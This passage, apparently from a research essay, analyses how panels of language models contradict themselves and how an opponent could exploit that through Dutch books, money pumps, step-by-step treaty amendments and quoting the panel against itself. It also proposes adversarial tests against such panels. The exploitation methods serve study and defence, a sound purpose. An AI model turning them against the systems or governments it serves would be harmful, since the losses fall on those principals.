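The questions have to be asked separately because no sensible model would knowingly pay 1.20 for a package that is certain to return 1. Paleka and colleagues similarly put related questions to their forecasters in separate queries to test whether the answers would be consistent. Many panels routinely ask questions this way, so the models never see the other half of the package.

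The separate requests often contain no record of earlier deals either. The professor would probably become suspicious on her third visit to the dean, but a model with no record of the first two visits would have no reason to. A lead model with every past deal in its context is much harder to exploit.

Whether deals bind depends on what happens after the models answer. If an official has to sign each deal, or can cancel it within a week, she may notice that the government is paying to end up where it started. Software that can make payments without approval removes that safeguard. In the arms talks, the neighbour would have to persuade the government to pay a non-refundable fee for each change to a provisional agreement. That seems unlikely in ordinary diplomacy but normal in a market where every trade has a price.

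### When verdicts cost money

Most yes-or-no panels fail the last condition. The arms panel's contradictory verdicts on p, r and q haven't cost the government anything so far, because the panel hasn't bought or sold anything.

Suppose the government treats every proposition the panel accepts as 80% likely and pays 0.80 for a ticket on it. The neighbour sells it tickets on p, r and "not q" for a total of 2.40. At most two of these propositions can be true, so the neighbour pays out at most 2, and the government loses at least 0.40. If the government instead treats each proposition as only 60% likely, it pays 1.80 for the three tickets and makes a profit whenever two of them win. The loss is certain only if each ticket costs more than two-thirds. Whether the contradiction leads to a sure loss therefore depends on how much confidence the government has in the verdicts when it acts on them.

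Inconsistent judgments can also lose money without any bets. Suppose that one government program lodges a formal protest whenever the panel accepts p and r. Another program withdraws the protest and pays the neighbour a million euros for its legal costs whenever the panel rejects q. After each protest, the neighbour can ask for a ruling on q and collect another million euros. Each program is reasonable on its own, but an official who looked at both would stop the payments immediately.

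### Refusing, planning and remembering

An obvious defence is to refuse suspicious bets. This would be impossible if degrees of belief were simply betting prices, because refusing a bet at a given price would show that the agent didn't have the corresponding degree of belief. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects that view based on an argument by Christensen. Alice's refusal is another reason to reject it. The offer of a bet can also be evidence, since the person offering it may know something the agent doesn't.

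A Dutch book is hard to notice because each deal looks fair on its own. A price of 0.60 is fair for a model that gives the event a 60% probability. A system can partly protect itself by requiring a margin. If it buys tickets only at 0.10 below its own probability, tickets on an event and its opposite, each given 60%, cost 1.00 together and it breaks even. A smaller margin is enough for ordinary noise. Paleka and colleagues only count a violation once the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to about 110%, which a margin of 0.05 per ticket would cover. The drawback is that the system turns down good deals that fall within the margin.

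Planning ahead stops the simplest money pump. Suppose the models can correctly predict that the neighbour will offer z, then y, then x, each for a fee of a million. They can also predict that once they held y, they would pay to return to x. Moving from z to y would therefore lead back to x after three fees, and a majority prefers to keep z after one. The panel pays once for z, which B and C wanted, and stops.

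But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works against agents who plan ahead. Applied to the panel, it goes like this. The government holds x, and the neighbour announces three offers in advance:

1. Pay 1 million now and keep x, with no further offers.
2. If you refuse, you may swap x for y, free of charge, and that will be the end of it.
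3. If you refuse that as well, you may swap x for z, also free.

The models reason backwards from the third offer, where B and C would take z. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between y and z, and A and B would take y. That makes the first offer a choice between y and x minus a million. A and C prefer x even at that price, so the government pays a million to keep what it already had. Gustafsson shows that with a longer series of offers the payment can be as large as the exploiter likes, provided small changes in money don't break the cycle of preferences.

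Earlier pumps of this kind relied on the assumption that an agent would keep trusting its own future rationality even after acting irrationally. This one doesn't need that assumption, because the choice an agent would make by looking ahead ends the dealings immediately. The neighbour must still convince the panel that the later offers will come.

It helps more if the program records past trades and refuses any swap that would return the government to an earlier offer with less money. In the first pump, it would block the third swap. The government would then hold y and be two million euros poorer, although A and C preferred x, which it had before paying anything. This isn't a sure loss, since B is happy with the result, but the neighbour has still collected two fees and chosen which offer the government ends up with.

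Gustafsson argues that this sort of policy is irrational for a person. By the last swap the earlier fees are gone, and all that matters is whether she prefers the new option to what she has. If she does, she has no reason to refuse it just because she once planned otherwise or could have had it for free. If she changes her preferences to stick to the plan, she in effect admits that the original ones were defective. An engineer could agree with this and still install the ledger, because it is meant to stop the payments whether or not the panel's preferences are rational.

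With a ledger, the program can rule out sure losses on bets. Before the system buys a ticket, the program adds up the system's gains and losses in every possible case and refuses the purchase if the system would lose in all of them. Once one model has paid 0.60 for a ticket on the launchers' departure, the system can pay at most 0.40 for the opposite ticket. The ledger has to include every model's deals with every customer, since an opponent can trade under two names. Checking also gets harder quickly, because twenty unconnected yes-or-no questions give about a million cases and each further question doubles the number.

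### Is the group irrational?

The last reply is that a group whose members disagree needn't be irrational. A bookie could make a certain profit from two strangers with different opinions about tomorrow's weather, and we wouldn't think that either of them, or the pair, had done anything wrong. Pettigrew sets out the argument that a group should agree because disagreement exposes it to a sure loss, but he thinks it fails. Bovens and Rabinowicz also warn against inferring too much from a Dutch book. Someone who is only 95% certain of a logical truth is open to a Dutch book, but this hardly supports a rule that everyone should be 90% certain of it. They take a Dutch book as a sign that something is wrong, but we still have to work out what it is.

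This reply is probably right about the models themselves. The image model and the diplomacy model have different evidence, so we shouldn't expect them to always agree. But the strangers each bet their own money, while both models bet the same government's money. The government loses its 0.20 even if both models are reasonable, and whoever let them trade from one account without comparing their bets made the mistake.

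Another argument for agreement relies on accuracy rather than a bookie. A model's error can be measured by the squared difference between its probability and the truth, which is 1 if the launchers leave and 0 if they stay. The image model's probability is 0.6 and the diplomacy model's output implies 0.4, so their errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever happens. If both probabilities had been 0.5, the total would have been 0.50 whatever happened. Pettigrew explains that this holds for a wide class of error measures, and he uses measures with the same properties in his replacement for the sure-loss argument. However, the argument gives the designer of a multi-model system only a weak reason to make the models agree, because the total counts each model's error separately, while outsiders rely on the accuracy of the combined answer.

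## What has been measured in systems of language models

An opponent can profit from a multi-model system only if the system contradicts itself, so it matters how often and by how much such systems do so. Measuring this takes care, because the individual models may be inconsistent before anyone combines them. Researchers have studied single models for longer, and their results give an idea of how much inconsistency a system starts with.

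### Incoherence in a single forecaster

A forecaster is open to a Dutch book if it gives two mutually exclusive outcomes a 60% chance each. It is also open to one if it gives them 50% and 51%, though that inconsistency hardly matters. To separate serious cases from trivial ones, Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee itself.

They treat the forecaster's probabilities as the prices of an automated market maker, a program that accepts any trade and moves its price accordingly. A trader who moves the price of a ticket from a to b earns ln b − ln a dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − b) − ln(1 − a) if it doesn't (ln is the natural logarithm). Suppose exactly one of two outcomes will happen, both tickets start at 0.60, and the opponent moves both prices to 0.50. Whichever outcome happens, the opponent earns

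(ln 0.5 − ln 0.6) + (ln 0.5 − ln 0.4) ≈ −0.18 + 0.22 = 0.04,

or four cents. In general, if the forecaster gives a statement the probability a and its denial the probability b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The profit is zero when a and b add up to 1. It is about a hundredth of a cent for 50% and 51%, and about one cent for 50% and 60%, Paleka and colleagues' threshold for a violation. The total for 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but the profit is almost six cents because errors near 0% or 100% cost more in this kind of market.

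They used the measure to test eight models from 2024 on ten kinds of connection between questions. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, and for some checks on conditional probabilities the correlation was above 0.9. But when they built a forecaster that corrected its own answers by betting them against each other, it became more consistent only on the checks used to correct it, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

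### Judges with inconsistent preferences

A single model that compares other models' answers can have circular preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge model compare three models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders because judges tend to favour an answer based on its position. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular for 4 to 8% of the instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's were circular for 21 to 23%. A judge that flipped a coin for each comparison would produce a circle 25% of the time (in two of the eight possible results), so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely better than chance. The large difference between these two old models is a reason not to apply either one's rate to current models.

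The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions to get overall win rates for 20 models. Combining many verdicts can therefore remove inconsistency as well as create it.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure of 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to a cluster in which a chain of preferences leads from any answer to any other and back. A single circle of preferences can place many answers in such a cluster. The paper also records a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, and ties help to close circles. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C but has A and C tied, all three answers count towards the figure.

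Newer models also give inconsistent answers about amounts of money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what someone wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In separate sessions, they asked for the most this person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another. If the models' valuations were stable, answers to the first kind of question would predict answers to the second.

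For every model, Ford and colleagues could reject the claim that one set of values explained all its answers. Even the best possible set missed the answers by an average of 2 to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45% for hotels. The two ways of asking gave significantly different results in 42 to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. They favoured opposite offers in 2 to 13% of comparisons, from one in 48 for GPT-5.5 to six in 48 for Claude Opus 4.8. Ford and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, and people are also inconsistent about what they would pay, so it isn't clear whether the models do worse than the people they stand in for.

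They also compared direct exchanges with exchanges in several steps, though without actually trading with the models. A money pump could exploit differences between the two. Suppose a model's answers imply that switching from flight A to flight M is worth $40 and from M to B $30, but that switching straight from A to B is worth $50. A trader could charge the model almost $70 for the two steps, then pay it a little over $50 to go straight back. The model would have its original flight and be almost $20 poorer. Direct and step-by-step answers differed significantly in 6% of the comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B and 69% for Claude Opus 4.8, although the differences were mostly smaller than those between the two ways of asking.

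All these faults are in the individual models, not the aggregation rule, so an experiment on the effects of combining models has to remove them first or at least measure them separately.

### Four specialists and one quote

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, did this for systems that send each question to a different model. In the opening example, the question is which kind of AI startup will have the largest US stock market debut in 2026: infrastructure, model lab, application or other. Four models each estimated the probability of one answer without knowing about the rest, and the four probabilities added up to 2.50. If the system used these probabilities as prices and bought a ticket on each answer that pays 1 if the answer is correct, it would be certain to lose 1.50.

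Kotawala measures the incoherence of such a quote by its distance from the nearest coherent one. The four probabilities here exceed 1 by 1.50 in total, and the shortest way to remove the excess is to subtract 0.375 from each. (This works as long as none of them drops below zero.) The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

√(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75.

The main experiment used 469 groups of connected questions. Most came from Paleka and colleagues' collection, and 67 came from the prediction market Polymarket. Four small or mid-sized models answered them: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Kotawala first adjusted each model's probabilities to be coherent across each group. A program then randomly assigned each question in the group to one of the four models and kept only that model's answer. Repeating this four times per group gave 1,876 combined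 quotes. Since each model's adjusted probabilities were coherent, any gap must come from combining them.

| Connection between the questions | What coherence requires | Combined quotes with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes happens (a partition) | The probabilities add up to 100% | 94% |
| A statement and its denial | The two probabilities add up to 100% | 66% |
| Two statements and "at least one is true" | The third is no lower than either of the others and no higher than their sum | 43% |
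| Two statements and "both are true" | The third is no higher than either of the others and no lower than their sum minus 100% | 33% |

Gaps are rarer in the last two rows because coherence only sets a range there, so models can disagree a little without leaving it. The figure for a statement and its denial is close to its maximum of three quarters, since the program gave both questions to the same model a quarter of the time and no gap was possible in those cases.

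However, these percentages include many tiny gaps. About half of the combined quotes that Kotawala later used for bets were within 0.004 of a coherent quote. The average gap was 0.118 for partitions and 0.058 for "both are true".

When Kotawala used four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of different models, the average gap was smaller, but 22 to 60% of it remained, depending on the connection. Some incoherence therefore appears just because separate sessions of one model give different answers. Random sampling doesn't fully explain this, since gaps also remained when the models always chose their most likely next word.

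Better models don't remove the gap either. Kotawala repeated the partition test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 (with reasoning switched off), DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The average gap fell by 39%, to 0.072, but 98% of the combined quotes still had a gap, and in 43% of cases it was above 0.05. More recent models may reduce the gap further, particularly when they can reason before they answer.

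Most of this work simulated a multi-model system by assigning models at random, whereas real systems try to send each question to a suitable model. In a smaller test on 20 partitions, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the specialists and wrote their instructions. The average gap was about half that under random assignment (0.113 against 0.231), but all 20 quotes still had a gap. Kotawala is the paper's only author, and its early versions were for workshops, so it would be good for another group to repeat the results.

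### Attempts to close the gap

For partitions, Kotawala tried three remedies that rely on the models themselves, and reports that all three failed. Giving each specialist search results slightly widened the average gap, from 0.260 to 0.283, likely because the results give a specialist more information about its own question but none about the other specialists' answers.

Telling the specialists that their outcomes were parts of one partition reduced the average gap to 0.066. Having another model reconcile the answers reduced it from 0.214 to 0.028 on a larger set of questions. Neither remedy was reliable. Over half of the quotes were still more than 0.05 from coherence after the first remedy, as were 15% after the second, and each remedy made some quotes worse. Most of the quotes that got worse had been nearly coherent, so a system could limit the damage by leaving small gaps alone.

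Kotawala succeeded with another approach, which gave a frontier reasoning model tools to consult specialists repeatedly and then submit a complete set of probabilities. None of its 200 quotes had a gap. This took almost seven calls per question, while a mathematical repair (moving the quote to the nearest coherent one) reaches the same result with one call per question and about a millisecond of computing. Kotawala admits that the comparison gives the repair an advantage, because the repair program received an exact list of the connections between the questions, while the models had to work them out from ordinary text. The repair would still need such a list in a system where users can ask anything, and the paper does not solve the problem of producing it.

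### What the gap costs

To measure the loss from incoherence, Kotawala imagined a bettor who splits a stake among the possible answers in proportion to the system's quotes, then does the same with the repaired quotes. Over 1,770 bets with known results, the natural logarithm of the payoff averaged 0.115 lower (a loss of 0.115 nats) with the original quotes than with the repaired ones. In a typical bet, this means a payoff about 11% smaller.

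The loss almost vanishes if the bettor uses a more careful method that makes the probabilities coherent before betting. On the 1,252 bets that had exactly one correct answer, the average loss was 0.168 nats for the simple bettor and 0.006 for the careful one, which is small enough to be chance. The simple bettor's average given earlier isn't quite comparable with these figures because it counts all the other bets as zero.

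Even 0.168 probably overstates the loss due to incoherence. Almost half of it comes from the partitions, where the bettor's allocation is coherent in both cases, because splitting a stake in proportion to the quotes already makes the shares add up to 100%. The two cases differ in how they remove the excess. Suppose the quotes are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing each by their sum puts 36% of the stake on the favourite, while subtracting 0.375 from each puts 52.5% on it. The second method does better whenever the favourite wins. The result may therefore show that the combined quotes gave favourites too little weight, which is a problem of accuracy rather than incoherence. With the frontier models, the estimated loss on partitions was 0.107 nats, but the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no loss.

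These calculations also assume that the bettor is a customer who trusts the system, not an opponent trading against it. An opponent's profit could be larger or smaller. Kotawala calculates an upper limit on the profit from a Dutch book at the quoted prices. This limit averages 0.137 for tickets that pay 1. The previous section's margin of 0.10 per ticket would cover much of this, though not the 1.50 in the example about stock market debuts.

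### Models that make the same mistakes

Kotawala's gaps come from disagreement among the models. If all four had given the same coherent probabilities, any mixture of their answers would have been coherent too. So it matters how much the models in a panel differ, and recent evidence suggests that models from different companies differ less than one would expect.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their majority counted as the right answer. The models tended to be wrong about the same pairs, with an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would carry the same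 information:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would amount to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

The panel was right 72% of the time. Nine judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if they had erred independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such pair. The best single judge did as well as the panel on this task and better on three others, though identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the human labellers agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Choosing one judge from each model family did not help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made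 their errors more alike.

Kohli's judges include some fairly old models, such as GPT-4o. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same pattern with newer ones. It compared three language models with Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. On the questions where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models and found that juries of three gained only 0.06 percentage points in accuracy once the judges were right about 89% of the time. Letting the models debate lowered their accuracy.

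Models that tend to make the same mistakes gain little from voting, but a panel of them should also contradict itself less often. Suppose that three models all adopt the same consistent position with probability c, and otherwise decide independently. When they share a position, the majority holds it too, so the panel can't contradict itself, but it also can't be more accurate than any one of them. Both the contradictions and the gain from voting come from the remaining cases, so both are multiplied by 1 − c. Three independent models that are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% by majority vote, a gain of 8.4 points. In the arms accord case, a panel of three models that picked their positions at random would contradict itself about 9.4% of the time. If c is 0.39, which in this simple model is also the correlation between the models' errors, the gain falls to 5.1 points and the rate of contradictions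 to 5.7%.

The link is even closer for probabilities. Suppose one model gives a statement 60% and its denial 40%, and another gives them 80% and 20%. If a router picks a model at random for each question, the two answers add up to 80% or 120% half the time. The gap, measured as the squared distance from the answers to the nearest pair that adds up to 100%, averages 0.01. Now suppose the system averages the models instead and answers 70%. If the statement is true, the squared error is 0.09, while the two models' own squared errors average 0.10. This improvement is also 0.01, because both numbers equal the variance of the models' probabilities. So whenever probabilities must add up to 100%, the same disagreement between models makes averaging worthwhile and random routing incoherent. The match is exact as long as correcting the answers to add up to 100% doesn't push any probability below zero.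 Kotawala's general version of the formula for the gap came within 7% of the measured values for three of the four connections.

The claim about contradictions is still an inference for votes, because Kohli measured accuracy and didn't test whether the panel's answers to connected questions were consistent. A high average correlation alone also doesn't guarantee a low rate of contradictions. Suppose model B habitually reads treaties narrowly, model C habitually distrusts photographs, and all three models agree about everything else. Their answers would match on most questions, but the panel would contradict itself almost every time launchers had moved in breach of an accord. Engineers who give copies of one model different roles, such as a strict lawyer and a sceptical analyst, might create this pattern.

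### The missing experiment

None of these experiments counted discursive dilemmas in a voting panel of language models, and none had an opponent try to exploit one. The rate in real panels could be far below the 9% for random answers, or above it if the roles are badly chosen.

Counting the dilemmas wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could have three models answer all three questions in many cases with the same structure as the arms accord, such as insurance claims or breaches of contract. They would exclude cases in which any model contradicted itself, then count how often the majority was inconsistent in the rest. They could then shuffle each model's sets of answers among the cases and count again. Shuffling keeps each model's general habits but removes any tendency to agree about particular cases, so a higher count afterward would confirm that the majority is inconsistent less often when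 models think alike. The test would need a fair number of cases, because even if 300 produced no dilemma, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Researchers should also ask the models the questions both all together and in separate sessions. Separate sessions will probably make more of the models individually inconsistent, and comparing the results would show how much of the inconsistency comes from how a system asks its questions.

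A test for exploitation must give the panel something to lose. The panel could control a budget and follow a fixed policy, such as paying 0.80 for a ticket on any proposition it accepts. An opponent, perhaps another language model, would choose the questions, their order and the offers. It could practise on copies of the panel but would have to make its profit on new cases. The test should count only profits that are guaranteed whatever the facts are, because an opponent that knows more about launchers can beat even a perfectly consistent panel.

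The same opponent should also play against each model alone, with the same budget and the same memory of earlier deals. If it can extract as much from a single model, the vote didn't cause the loss. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that a single model could easily lose that much when the deals concern preferences. If the panel loses clearly more than any of its members does, the aggregation rule has created a weakness that none of them had.

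## How opponents use a group's inconsistent positions in bargaining and conflict

Someone who bets against an inconsistent panel wants to profit whatever the facts turn out to be. A negotiator will usually settle for less, such as better terms, a delay or a good excuse. That makes a contradiction easier to use in bargaining than in betting, because the panel only has to publish its answers or accept a change to a draft, rather than stake money on its beliefs.

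### Quoting the panel against itself

In the arms case, the panel has announced that launchers moved into the zone, that the accord forbids this, and that there was no breach. Any two of these statements imply that the third is false. The neighbouring state can therefore choose the two that suit it and present the conclusion as the government's own view.

If the neighbour wants to refuse an inspection, it can say that the accord forbids launchers and nobody has breached it, so there are no launchers to inspect. If it wants to keep its launchers in place, it can say that they moved and there was no breach, so the accord must allow them. If the government wants to put its own launchers in the zone, the neighbour can quote the panel's ruling that the accord forbids it.

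If the panel were consistent, these arguments would also have drawbacks for the neighbour. If the panel held that launchers had moved and the accord allowed it, the neighbour could keep its launchers, but the government could bring in its own. If it held that the accord forbade launchers and none had moved, the government could not bring any in, but the neighbour would have no defence when somebody found its launchers. The panel's contradictory position lets the neighbour keep its launchers while the government is barred from bringing in its own.

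How much an opponent gains by pointing out the inconsistency depends on the audience. A government much stronger than its neighbour can ignore the argument, and any government can withdraw a statement. But an ally deciding whether to join sanctions will want to know why it should punish a breach that the government's own panel denied.

The contradiction also makes the government's threats hard to interpret. Suppose the government has promised to restrict trade after any breach. The panel's answers about the launchers and the clause imply that restrictions will follow, but its verdict implies that they won't. Bueno de Mesquita, in the review *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models*, credits Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour with showing that deterrence requires the will to retaliate as well as the means. A panel that accepts every element of a breach but denies the breach raises doubts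 about that will. The neighbour can suffer too, if it relies on the verdict and the government acts on the other two answers.

### One amendment at a time

In treaty talks the neighbour can do without the fees of a money pump, because it profits from the terms themselves.

Suppose a draft treaty obliges the neighbour to allow 10 inspections a year, open 10 border crossings and pay 10 million euros a year in compensation. The government has told model A to look after security, B trade and C the budget. Each follows its instruction so literally that A compares drafts only by inspections, B only by crossings and C only by compensation. The neighbour proposes three amendments, and for each one the panel votes between the amended draft and the current one.

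| Draft | Inspections | Crossings | Compensation (million euros) | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| Amendment 1 | 11 | 11 | 5 | A, B |
| Amendment 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | A, C |
| Amendment 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | B, C |

Each amendment raises two of the numbers by one and cuts the third by five. After three votes the neighbour owes less of everything, and all three models prefer the original draft. Three more amendments of the same kind would bring every number down to 4. McKelvey's theorem implies that such sequences of amendments also exist when the models are less single-minded and their disagreements are much milder.

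The panel could protect itself by comparing each amendment with the original draft as well as the current one. B and C would then reject the second amendment, because both prefer the original. The first would still pass, and so would a further one that gave the government 12 inspections, 12 crossings and no compensation, because A and B prefer it to both earlier drafts. The comparison prevents cycling, but two models could still repeatedly pass amendments that benefit them and harm the third.

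### Litigants who choose the order of cases

In the United States, the order in which cases reach a court can affect what the law becomes through precedent. Stearns (2013) argues in *Grains of Sand or Butterfly Effect* that interest groups which sue to change the law will try to bring their cases in a favourable order.

His example is a pair of 1982 Supreme Court decisions on state measures in Washington and California that restricted busing (taking pupils to more distant schools to achieve racial integration). One majority struck down the Washington measure, another upheld the Californian one, and a third majority thought the two cases were indistinguishable. These three views can't all be right, so the Court was in the same position as the arms panel. If the justices had felt bound by whichever case came first, they would have struck down both measures if they had started with the Washington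 case and upheld both if they had started with the Californian one.

This is a thought experiment about real votes. The Court decided both cases on the same day, so nobody gained anything from the order. Stearns accepts that some justices might have voted differently if the first decision had bound them in the second. The Court also chooses most of its cases, although he points out that it can hardly refuse when lower courts disagree, and litigants can help create such disagreements.

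Stearns thinks the Court's rules on *standing*, which determine who may sue, give it a defence. Plaintiffs must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. An interest group that wants to bring the most useful case next therefore has to wait until someone suffers a suitable injury. In *Allen v. Wright* (1984), for example, parents of Black children in public schools objected to tax exemptions for private schools that discriminated. The Court ruled that they lacked standing because the link between the exemptions and their own children's schools was too indirect. To Stearns, the parents seemed mainly to want to change the law.

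In his encyclopedia entry *Article III and Public Choice Theory*, Stearns (2000) adds that the Court tightened these rules when its members were most prone to cyclical preferences. That timing fits his theory, but he doesn't claim that the justices had cycles in mind. His critics Jonathan Siegel and Heather Elliott reply that interest groups create suitable cases anyway, and Siegel compares the rules to a few grains of sand in the Court's machinery. Stearns answers that even a delay of a few years matters, because judges and lower-court rulings change in the meantime.

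A panel of models could copy the defence by ruling only on events that have happened, which would make it harder for the neighbour to ask a series of convenient hypothetical questions. But the critics' objection also applies to the panel, because a state with launchers can produce an event whenever it needs one.

### A cabinet that approved one step after another

*Framing the National Interest* (Maoz, 1990) examines how small groups made foreign policy decisions in American and Israeli crises. Psychologists had noticed that people often change their choices during group discussions, and usually explained this as a change in preferences. Maoz suggests that their preferences may instead stay the same while somebody manipulates the decision process.

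In December 1981 a majority of the Israeli cabinet rejected a plan for a large-scale invasion of Lebanon. At least five attempts to win support for some kind of invasion failed over the next five months. In May 1982 a limited plan won a majority, but seven of the eighteen ministers voted against it, and its supporters shelved it.

The invasion went ahead in June, and defence minister Ariel Sharon then repeatedly ordered advances that the cabinet hadn't approved. On 21 and 22 June the army moved forward near Beirut despite a cease-fire. The cabinet told Sharon to stop, but he refused. At a special meeting on 24 June, when the operation was nearly complete, the ministers approved the rest of it.

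As with the treaty amendments, each decision started from the situation the previous step had created. However, the ministers' preferences need not have been circular, since a minister can consistently prefer no attack to an attack, and a finished attack to a half-finished one. The case is therefore good evidence that small steps can take a group somewhere it had refused to go, but weak evidence about cycles. Sharon was also an insider who commanded an army, and a foreign negotiator may have neither advantage. Maoz admits that the purpose and effect of such manipulation are extremely hard to establish, since doing so requires knowing what each member intended.

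He also notes that the organisation of a group matters. Henry Kissinger, as national security adviser, controlled almost all the information that reached President Nixon about policy problems, so he could easily present a problem the way he wanted. A model that summarises the evidence for all the other models in a system is in much the same position, and an outsider who can influence that summary may not need to influence anything else.

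### Buying a committee for five euros

An outsider can sometimes win even when the members agree. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives a mathematical model in which every member of a committee opposes a proposal, yet an outsider gets them to pass it for almost nothing. The outsider promises a large bribe only for a *pivotal* vote, meaning a yes without which the proposal would have failed.

Take a committee of five, in which three votes are enough. Each member loses 1,000 euros if the proposal passes. The outsider promises every member 1 euro for voting yes, plus another 1,000 if that vote is pivotal. One member's gain or loss in euros then depends on the other four like this:

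| Yes votes among the other four | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the proposal fails anyway) | 0 | +1 |
| 2 (her vote decides) | 0 | +1 |
| 3 or 4 (the proposal passes anyway) | −1,000 | −999 |

Whatever the others do, she is a euro better off voting yes. All five members therefore vote yes, and since no single vote is pivotal, nobody collects the 1,000. The outsider pays 5 euros in total, while the members lose almost 5,000. A single decision-maker with the same interests would have cost just over 1,000 to bribe. Plain bribes, which reward a yes vote whether or not it is pivotal, would have cost just over 3,000, because the outsider would have to compensate three members in full.

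Discussing the offer beforehand doesn't help the members unless they can bind themselves, for example with a contract that fines anyone who votes yes. But the result depends on the outsider's promises being believable and on there being no rival bidder. According to the published version, Dal Bó (2007), a key condition is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. If the votes are secret, the outsider can't do this, and the price rises to 3,000 euros. If the proposal needs unanimous support, every yes vote is decisive and the price is 5,000 euros. If each member loses 400 euros by being seen to vote yes, perhaps because her constituents object, the outsider has to pay about 2,000 euros.

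*Bribing Voters* contains no experiment. Dal Bó suggests that the model may help explain why lobbyists seem to obtain favours worth far more than they spend, but that pattern could have many causes. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) reach a similar result for an outsider who publicly offers small bribes to a large majority. Members accept because they expect the proposal to pass anyway. In their model, a committee costs more to buy when its members are diverse and a large majority is required, but adding members lowers the cost.

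The committee's position is consistent throughout, so a check for contradictions wouldn't reveal any of this. The trick wouldn't work directly on a typical panel of language models, because they have no use for money. It could work on AI agents with their own budgets or targets, such as purchasing agents that represent different departments of a company and vote on a shared supplier.

### From committees to language models

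The evidence about bargaining comes from people or from idealised voters. Experiments on language models have shown only some of the inconsistencies a rival would need to exploit. Ford and colleagues found that single models value the same offers inconsistently, and Kotawala found that mixing the answers of different models produces incoherent probabilities. Nobody in those experiments negotiated with the models, so the claim that a rival could use such faults to win a better treaty is an inference.

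The inference is fairly safe for quotation, which requires only a published contradiction. It is weaker for the treaty amendments, because a model that retains the earlier drafts, or an official who has to sign the treaty, might detect that the terms are getting worse.

### States with a single decision-maker

Many theories of war leave no room for such problems, because they treat each state as one actor. In *The War Trap* (1981), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita used expected utility to explain wars. In his theory, a state weights the values of winning and losing by their probabilities and considers war only if the result is a gain. According to *War – What is it Good For?*, an online review of the book, he estimated these gains from countries' resources, the distances between them and the similarity of their military alliances. The result is a single number for what one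 country could expect to gain by attacking another.

A calculation like this has to measure the gain to a particular decision-maker. Treating the state as if one leader with consistent preferences ruled it guarantees a ranking of victory, defeat and the status quo, which the theory can then use to predict what the leader will choose. A cabinet with cyclic preferences has no such ranking, so there may be no best option for it to choose.

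Scholars have also found the assumption natural for a historical reason. In his later review, Bueno de Mesquita explains that the realist school, which long dominated the field, drew its main insights from European monarchies, where the king's wishes could pass for the national interest. He now prefers models of politics within states, mostly because leaders may gain from a war that harms their citizens. This problem differs from a cycle because a selfish leader can have consistent preferences.

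The theory in *The War Trap* did well in the book's own statistical tests, but the results give limited support to the single-actor assumption. *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, an article in *World Politics*, argues that the theory doesn't follow from the book's assumptions and that the version the book tested is more plausibly a form of a rival theory.

Cycles would also complicate the more recent approach in Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), which starts from the puzzle that wars are costly but still recur. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 million euros, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 20 million. Each can expect 30 million from a war, so both would do better with any division that gives each side more than that. According to Bueno de Mesquita's summary, Fearon concludes that rational states fight only if they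 have different information, can't trust each other to keep an agreement, or can't divide what they are fighting over.

When a dispute is only about how much money or land each side gets, it does little harm to treat a panel as a single actor. Each model has a minimum that it would accept instead of war, and a majority accepts an offer exactly when it reaches the middle one of the three minimums. With more complicated treaties this can break down. Suppose the choice is between a trade treaty, a border treaty and war, and the models rank them like this:

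- Model A: trade treaty, border treaty, war
- Model B: border treaty, war, trade treaty
- Model C: war, trade treaty, border treaty

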